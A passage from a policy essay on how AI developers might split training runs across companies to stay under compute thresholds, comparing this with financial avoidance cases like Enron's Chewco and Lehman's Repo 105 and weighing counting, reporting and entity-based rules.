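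By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model." It must consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Counting affiliates' computation, or the computation used to train a model's distillation parents, would close some of the gaps, but it would require information that cloud companies, and sometimes developers themselves, do not have. The legislature would have to pass any change to the definitions, because the department can only make recommendations.

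## What the cases share, and consolidation tests applied to a split training run

The table compares the main cases on the same points. The Edwards row gives the FTC's allegations, because the company settled and said it had complied with the law.

| Case | What the split moved or divided | Line | What tied the pieces together | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's Chewco | An energy partnership with about $700 million of debt | Outside equity of 3 percent | Enron's loan guarantee | The board asked questions after press reports in 2001 | FIN 46 |
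| Lending through SPEs under Basel I | Loans that an SPE made in the bank's place | 8 percent capital on the bank's own loans | The bank's promise to bear the first losses | Supervisors already knew | The 2001 recourse rule |
| Expected loss notes | A thin slice of a conduit's losses | A majority of expected losses | The bank's guarantee of all further losses | The financial press reported it within months | FAS 167 |
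| Conduits with 364-day credit lines | Customer loans and securities | Commitments of more than a year | A credit line that the bank renewed every year | Investors left in August 2007 and the banks had to pay | The end of the capital exclusion |
| Lehman's Repo 105 | About $50 billion of bonds, for a week or so | Cash worth about 98 percent of the bonds | An agreement to buy the bonds back | An examiner's report after the bankruptcy | ASU 2011-03 |
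| Cash deposits | One person's cash | $10,000 in a day at one bank | The same owner | Bank staff noticed a pattern | The offence of structuring |
| Edwards and Genesis | A purchase price | $119.5 million | A $25 million investment agreed alongside the purchase | The FTC was investigating another merger | $12 million in penalties under an existing rule |

Meta's data-centre ventures are not in the table. Critics dispute the accounting, but no regulator has found that Meta escaped a duty.

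In every case, somebody divided an activity so that a rule counted only part of it, while the economic result stayed nearly the same. A contract usually linked the pieces, and somebody had a copy from the start. Enron's files contained the letter about Chewco's cash collateral, and Moody's described the conduits' guarantees in its reports. But nobody had both all the documents and a reason to add the pieces together.

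The cases differ in how far they broke a rule. Chewco failed the test that Enron claimed to meet. The banks mostly met theirs, and American regulators knowingly allowed much of what the banks did. Lehman transferred bonds to independent firms, which no consolidation rule covered. Cash deposits may involve no contract, and whether two deposits are an offence depends only on the owner's purpose.

The replacement rules also differ. FIN 46 replaced one numerical threshold with another. The later rules depend on the firm's actual ties to the assets. FAS 167 looks at who has power over the vehicle, and ASU 2011-03 looks at whether the firm must take its securities back. To avoid these rules, a firm generally has to give up that power or the arrangement that returns the securities.

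These cases are weak evidence of how often splitting succeeds. The table includes only splits that firms practised openly or that somebody discovered, often after the firm was already in trouble. It would omit a hidden split that never lost money and never attracted an investigator.

### Four tests for one training run

Suppose a law puts duties on the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a developer called Hazel wants to build one large model. Hazel arranges for four companies to train parts of it, then combines their weights, with a final round of training small enough to ignore. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) mentions training parts of a model separately and joining them as a possible form of compute structuring, but adds that nobody yet knows whether it would work for the largest models.

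The figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the line is at 10.

| Company | Link to Hazel | By legal entity | By majority ownership | By power plus benefit | By contribution to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ivy | Hazel owns all of it | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Juniper | Hazel owns 20 percent, directs the training and receives the weights | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Larch | Independent; Hazel buys its weights | – | – | – | 2 |
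| Hazel's total | | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Above the line? | | No | No | Yes | Yes |

**Legal entity.** Counting each company separately is easy, and every company knows its own figure. But anyone can avoid the rule by registering another company, so the test does little to stop deliberate splitting. It also misses Ivy even when nobody meant to avoid the rule, since large firms often have subsidiaries for tax or employment reasons.

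**Majority ownership.** This test adds Ivy's computation to Hazel's, and company records usually show who owns a majority. It misses Juniper, although Hazel decides how Juniper trains and gets the result. Hazel could also exclude Ivy by selling 51 percent of it while keeping a contract for the weights. The test can also catch the wrong firms if the law adds up a group's computation regardless of whether it went into the same model. A holding company whose two laboratories each train a competing model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would have a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, though neither model reaches the threshold.

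The **power plus benefit** test, adapted from FAS 167, depends on who directs the activities that matter most to the model (probably the choice of data, the design and the decision to stop) and who receives a significant share of the benefit. Hazel does both at Juniper, so all of Juniper's 4 × 10^25 has to count, just as accountants consolidate a whole VIE. If Hazel counted only its 20 percent share, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25 and the model would fall below the threshold.

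The test would lead to the same arguments as Meta's accounts, because the result depends on which activity matters most. If Juniper's other owners chose the data while Hazel chose the design, each could say that the other had the power. The test could also repeat the problem FASB had with fund managers. A contractor that trains a model for a client and keeps a copy for its own research has both power and benefit, so it might be held responsible for a model that the client owns and sells.

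**Contribution to the model.** This test counts everything that went into the final weights, regardless of ownership. It is the only one of the four that includes Larch, whose work Hazel never directed. It is close to the European Commission's approach to merged weights. But Hazel needs a figure from Larch, which Larch may not have kept or may not want to share.

It is also hard to define what counts as one model's contribution to another. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a model above the threshold that largely automates the discovery of a better design, which its developer then uses to train a second model with much less computation. They ask whether the second model should count as above the threshold because of where its design came from, and what to do if human researchers contributed too. A broad definition of contribution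 would eventually connect nearly every model to an earlier one, while a definition limited to weights would leave out distillation.

All four tests work only if the training ends in a single model. Like the EU's count, they would miss a product that used Hazel's four models side by side without merging them.

### Companies that build on the same open model

Counting by contribution goes wrong most visibly with open models. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and 200 unrelated companies each train their own copy with another 6 × 10^24:

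(9.5 × 10^25) + (0.6 × 10^25) = 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP

Although each of the 200 did about 6 percent of the work and none coordinated with the others, all of them are now above the threshold and the original developer is below it.

A minimum share of the original training compute would exclude the 200 companies. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of that compute. They chose this figure because they found a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2 percent once fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent. In the example, 15 percent is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above what the 200 companies used. The Commission's one-third test for modifiers would set the threshold at about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could stay below either threshold by splitting its training into rounds, so the law would have to add up successive rounds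 by the same company.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, exclude free open resources. They argue that the computation behind these resources is often impossible to trace, and that anyone can already use them. They count only the computation a developer pays for through its own activities, purchases and partnerships. Their definition of a developer can include several legal entities in a formal partnership.

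Under these principles, each of the 200 companies has a total of 6 × 10^24. Hazel's total is still 1.3 × 10^26 because it partnered with Juniper and bought from Larch. If Larch had published its weights for free without any agreement with Hazel, Hazel's total would be 1.1 × 10^26.

The exclusion would let a developer publish a half-trained model and then resume training it as though it were someone else's. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count a developer's own open releases if they are recent, for example from the six months before the new project began. They also treat formal partners as one developer, so two companies with a contract could not use such a release to divide the work either. This rule would be harder to apply to an unwritten understanding, like the promises to the LJM partnerships that Enron's investigators could neither prove nor rule out.

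Casper and colleagues would also count a teacher model used in distillation and any abandoned branches of a project. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to show how much a narrow count can omit. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of training the model's teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations. Its method is easier to apply, but it lets a developer move work into an exempt category.

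### Records without a second copy

A financial investigator can usually check more than one record of a transaction. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, and a loan also appears as a debt in the borrower's books and an asset in the lender's. Barclays, for example, had its own records of the Chewco loan, regardless of what Enron did with its copies.

Renting computing capacity leaves a similar record, because the cloud company has to bill for it. According to Seferis and Fist, cloud companies already record which hardware a customer reserved and for how long, how much data moved in and out, and how much energy the machines used. They do not record the customer's code or data, so the records can show how many operations the chips could have performed but not what the operations were for. A developer that trains on its own chips may have the only copy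 of such records.

Outsiders don't routinely check the totals either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm a total or to check that a developer disclosed every run. Financial auditors don't guarantee accurate reporting, since Andersen and Ernst & Young accepted the accounting that later discredited Enron and Lehman. But without auditors, investigators would have had much less evidence for reconstructing what happened.

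Losses can also expose hidden support, because somebody has to pay when a vehicle's assets lose value. The sponsoring banks' payments in 2007 showed that they had been bearing the risk. A split training run requires no such later payment, and Hazel's model works equally well whether or not Hazel reported Juniper's share. A regulator might become suspicious if the model were much better than its reported total would suggest, but better data or algorithms could explain the difference just as well.

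AI training also moves faster. The error in Enron's accounts over Chewco lasted four years, while Seferis and Fist put a typical large training run at about 100 days. If an investigation took as long as Enron's, the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time it finished.

### One set of weights and many chips

In other respects a training run is easier to trace than money. Cash from two deposits can be spent separately and never be recombined. The parts of a split run are worth little to Hazel until somebody combines them, so the run ends with one company holding one set of weights. A regulator can start with that company and ask where the weights came from, which is easier than starting with thousands of data-centre customers and guessing which of them belong together. This does not work for distillation, which leaves no weights to trace.

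A run also needs physical chips. Newer methods let distant sites exchange updates much less often, but Kryś and colleagues emphasise that this doesn't reduce the computation required. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The paper proves that a developer cannot lower the chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time each.

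Suppose each chip saves snapshots at random, once every 100 days on average, and a run needs 100,000 chip-days.

| How the developer runs it | Chance that a chip holds a snapshot | Chips that hold one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 100 days | 63% | About 630 |
| 2,000 chips for 50 days | 39% | About 790 |

In the second arrangement, each chip is less likely to hold evidence, but an inspector has a better chance of finding one that does because so many more chips are involved. By contrast, a person who makes more and smaller cash deposits becomes harder to notice at any one bank.

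This advantage depends on chips that save snapshots and on inspectors who know where the chips are, and no current AI law provides for either. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. It suggests that if developers could train a dangerous model on many small clusters, regulators might have to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitor smaller ones. Monitoring smaller clusters would extend the intrusion to many users who have nothing to do with large models.

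Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting compute structuring is probably feasible. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can handle the largest runs, that those companies verify their customers' identities, and that they share usage data with one another or a regulator. They acknowledge that such sharing is only partly in place. Kryś and colleagues are less optimistic, because work on customer checks and monitoring has not kept up with the training methods. Both could be right, since Seferis and Fist consider what cloud companies could do, while Kryś and colleagues consider what they have done so far. Kryś and colleagues are also uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt compute structuring.

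### A line with an anti-avoidance clause

A legislature could keep a simple threshold and let regulators disregard any arrangement whose purpose was to stay below it, as Rule 801.90 does for mergers. Most developers would then know in advance whether the law applied to them, and the legislature would not have to foresee every way of splitting a training run.

Suppose the law counts majority-owned companies, so that Hazel's total is 7 × 10^25. If Hazel created Juniper to stay below the threshold, the regulator adds Juniper's 4 × 10^25 and the model is covered. If Hazel created Juniper because no single site had enough electricity, the total remains 7 × 10^25 and the same model is not covered.

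Electricity is a plausible reason to split a run. Kryś and colleagues report that the largest runs already need well over 100 megawatts. Developers used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, and more are likely to do so as demand for power grows. A clause that depends on purpose would therefore apply mainly to developers who put an improper reason in writing, as Edwards allegedly did.

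The rule on connected borrowers avoids this problem, because a bank has to add up their loans whatever the reason for them. A similar rule for training would count Juniper in both versions of the example. This would be fair even to a developer that was short of electricity, because it would only have to report the size of the model it had trained and would not be accused of anything. A purpose clause would still be useful as a backstop for arrangements that the counting rule missed.

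### Reports from below the line

A regulator could also require reports well below the threshold for the main duties. Suppose any company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has to file a short report naming everyone who will receive the weights. Hazel, Ivy, Juniper and Larch would each have to file one. The regulator could then see that all four sets of weights went to Hazel, and add up the four companies' training compute to get 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, without deciding who controlled whom.

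A developer could also split a run to stay within a lower threshold, but more companies would have to take part. Keeping every part of Hazel's model at or below 10^25 FLOP would take at least 13 companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) similarly argues that, with a well-chosen threshold, a customer would need more than ten cloud companies to hide a large run and would struggle to find that many with enough chips. The argument is weaker for developers with their own data centres.

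Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report in which the developer explains its estimates and justifies any omissions, so that an auditor can check both. They also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, because one can be used when the other is missing. If Larch refuses to say how much computation it used, Hazel still has an invoice. At the optimistic price that Heim and Koessler use, 2 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so an invoice for that amount would suggest a training run of about that size. The invoice would be poor evidence if Larch sold the same weights to 20 customers and charged each of them a twentieth of its costs.

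Reporting is less burdensome than the duties it might lead to, but more companies have to do it. Heim and Koessler warn that any fixed threshold covers smaller developers as computation gets cheaper, and a lower threshold reaches them sooner. Reporting also depends on companies deciding for themselves whether they are covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts at the governor's request, cites an earlier New York AI law as a warning. Companies could decide for themselves whether that law applied to them, and many concluded that they had nothing to report.

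### If compute is the wrong measure

Every test so far is useful only if total compute is worth knowing, and Dean Ball argued in 2024 that it soon would not be. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he compares compute thresholds with American banking law, which regulates banks more strictly as they grow. Banks generally want to grow, so they give something up if they stay small to avoid regulation. Developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. He concluded that legislators would have to either keep raising the threshold so that it covered only the largest companies, or leave it alone and eventually regulate much of the industry.

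This is a real difference from the banking cases, but it concerns efficiency more than splitting. A developer saves money if it finds a way to train the same model with half the computation, but not if it only divides the run among four companies.

Other critics doubt the link between compute and danger. Sara Hooker, as *Beyond Training* summarises her, argues that the relationship is unstable, that danger does not consistently rise with compute, and that compute does not capture how people use a model after training. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that developers were moving away from ever larger pre-training runs, which would weaken rules that assume such runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 compute threshold in SB 1047, a California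 bill that the governor vetoed that year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls pre-training compute a good example of a proxy that can fail. It instead defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter that leads to closer examination, and *The California Report* says a threshold should never be used alone. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that thresholds are the best available way to keep the burden of regulation off small developers. Capability tests would match the risk more closely, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would give companies a reason not to look for them.

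The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal agency develop and regularly update a definition based on capabilities. It notes that the European Commission can already amend its thresholds to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware.

Basel I had the same two defects. It missed some of the risk that banks kept, and it measured the rest crudely. Counting every loan would have fixed only the first defect. Similarly, a perfect rule for adding up split runs would put Hazel's model above the threshold but leave o1-mini below it.

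### Duties on the whole firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the duties apply to companies, instead of using a property of the model to decide who is regulated. Their sample wording for a law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They take no position on which duties are best, and the options could range from publishing basic information to something as strict as nuclear licensing.

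They first argue that computation is hard to count. A run may fail and restart from an earlier point, a model may keep learning while customers use it, and each American state could decide differently how to count such cases. A company's spending is easier to understand, and the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the list of frontier models.

They also argue that many of the risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or combine a hundred small models into a system that is more dangerous than one large one. This is why American law often regulates banks and insurers as institutions but approves medicines one product at a time. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but even a bank's safest product can quickly become dangerous if the bank is badly run.

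Another advantage is that nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. Covered companies could report regularly on the capabilities they had found in any of their systems, and again before any decision likely to increase those capabilities substantially. If Hazel spent $1.5 billion a year, it would be covered whether it merged its four models or kept them separate.

The obvious objection is that companies can be split too. Suppose Hazel spends $600 million, Ivy $250 million and Juniper $350 million. None reaches $1 billion alone, and Hazel and Ivy together reach only $850 million. Adding Juniper brings the total to $1.2 billion, so the law again needs a rule about whether to count a company like Juniper, in which Hazel owns 20 percent.

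Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have rules for this. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for their company's debts, and bankruptcy judges can combine the assets and debts of related companies. Several companies can count as one employer under labour law, and banking law has tests for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these methods to work even better for AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that an evasive reorganisation would be obvious.

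The small number makes a reorganisation easier to notice, but noticing it is not enough to tell whether it is evasive. Citigroup's conduits, for example, were well known, and its regulators had approved their treatment. The existing doctrines should work better for Ivy, which Hazel owns, than for Juniper, where Hazel's power comes from a contract.

A spending test does have one advantage over an ownership test, because money Hazel pays Juniper for training is part of Hazel's own research budget whoever owns Juniper. But a company can spread its payments over several years. If outside investors financed Juniper's $350 million and Hazel repaid them through fees of $70 million a year, Hazel and Ivy would spend $920 million in the year of the training and stay below the threshold. Meta's leases spread the cost of a campus over many years in much the same way, for reasons unrelated to any AI law.

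A more serious objection is that some dangerous models may come from companies that spend much less. *The California Report* cites DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic might look small by conventional measures such as headcount. It also warns that general measures of size would include large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold for AI research spending would exclude those companies, but it would still miss developers that build dangerous models on small budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for the developers left out.

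Another way to regulate firms is through a body they belong to. A 2026 article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Somebody would still have to define "frontier developer" to decide who must join.

Model and company triggers can also be combined, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. California's strictest duties already apply only to developers with both a frontier model and large group revenue. A developer can avoid such a rule by bringing either figure below its threshold, so a very large company could avoid it by splitting only the training run. If exceeding either threshold were enough to trigger the rule, the company would have to split both the run and itself. This would make the rule harder to avoid, but it would also cover large companies that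 had never trained a model near the model threshold.
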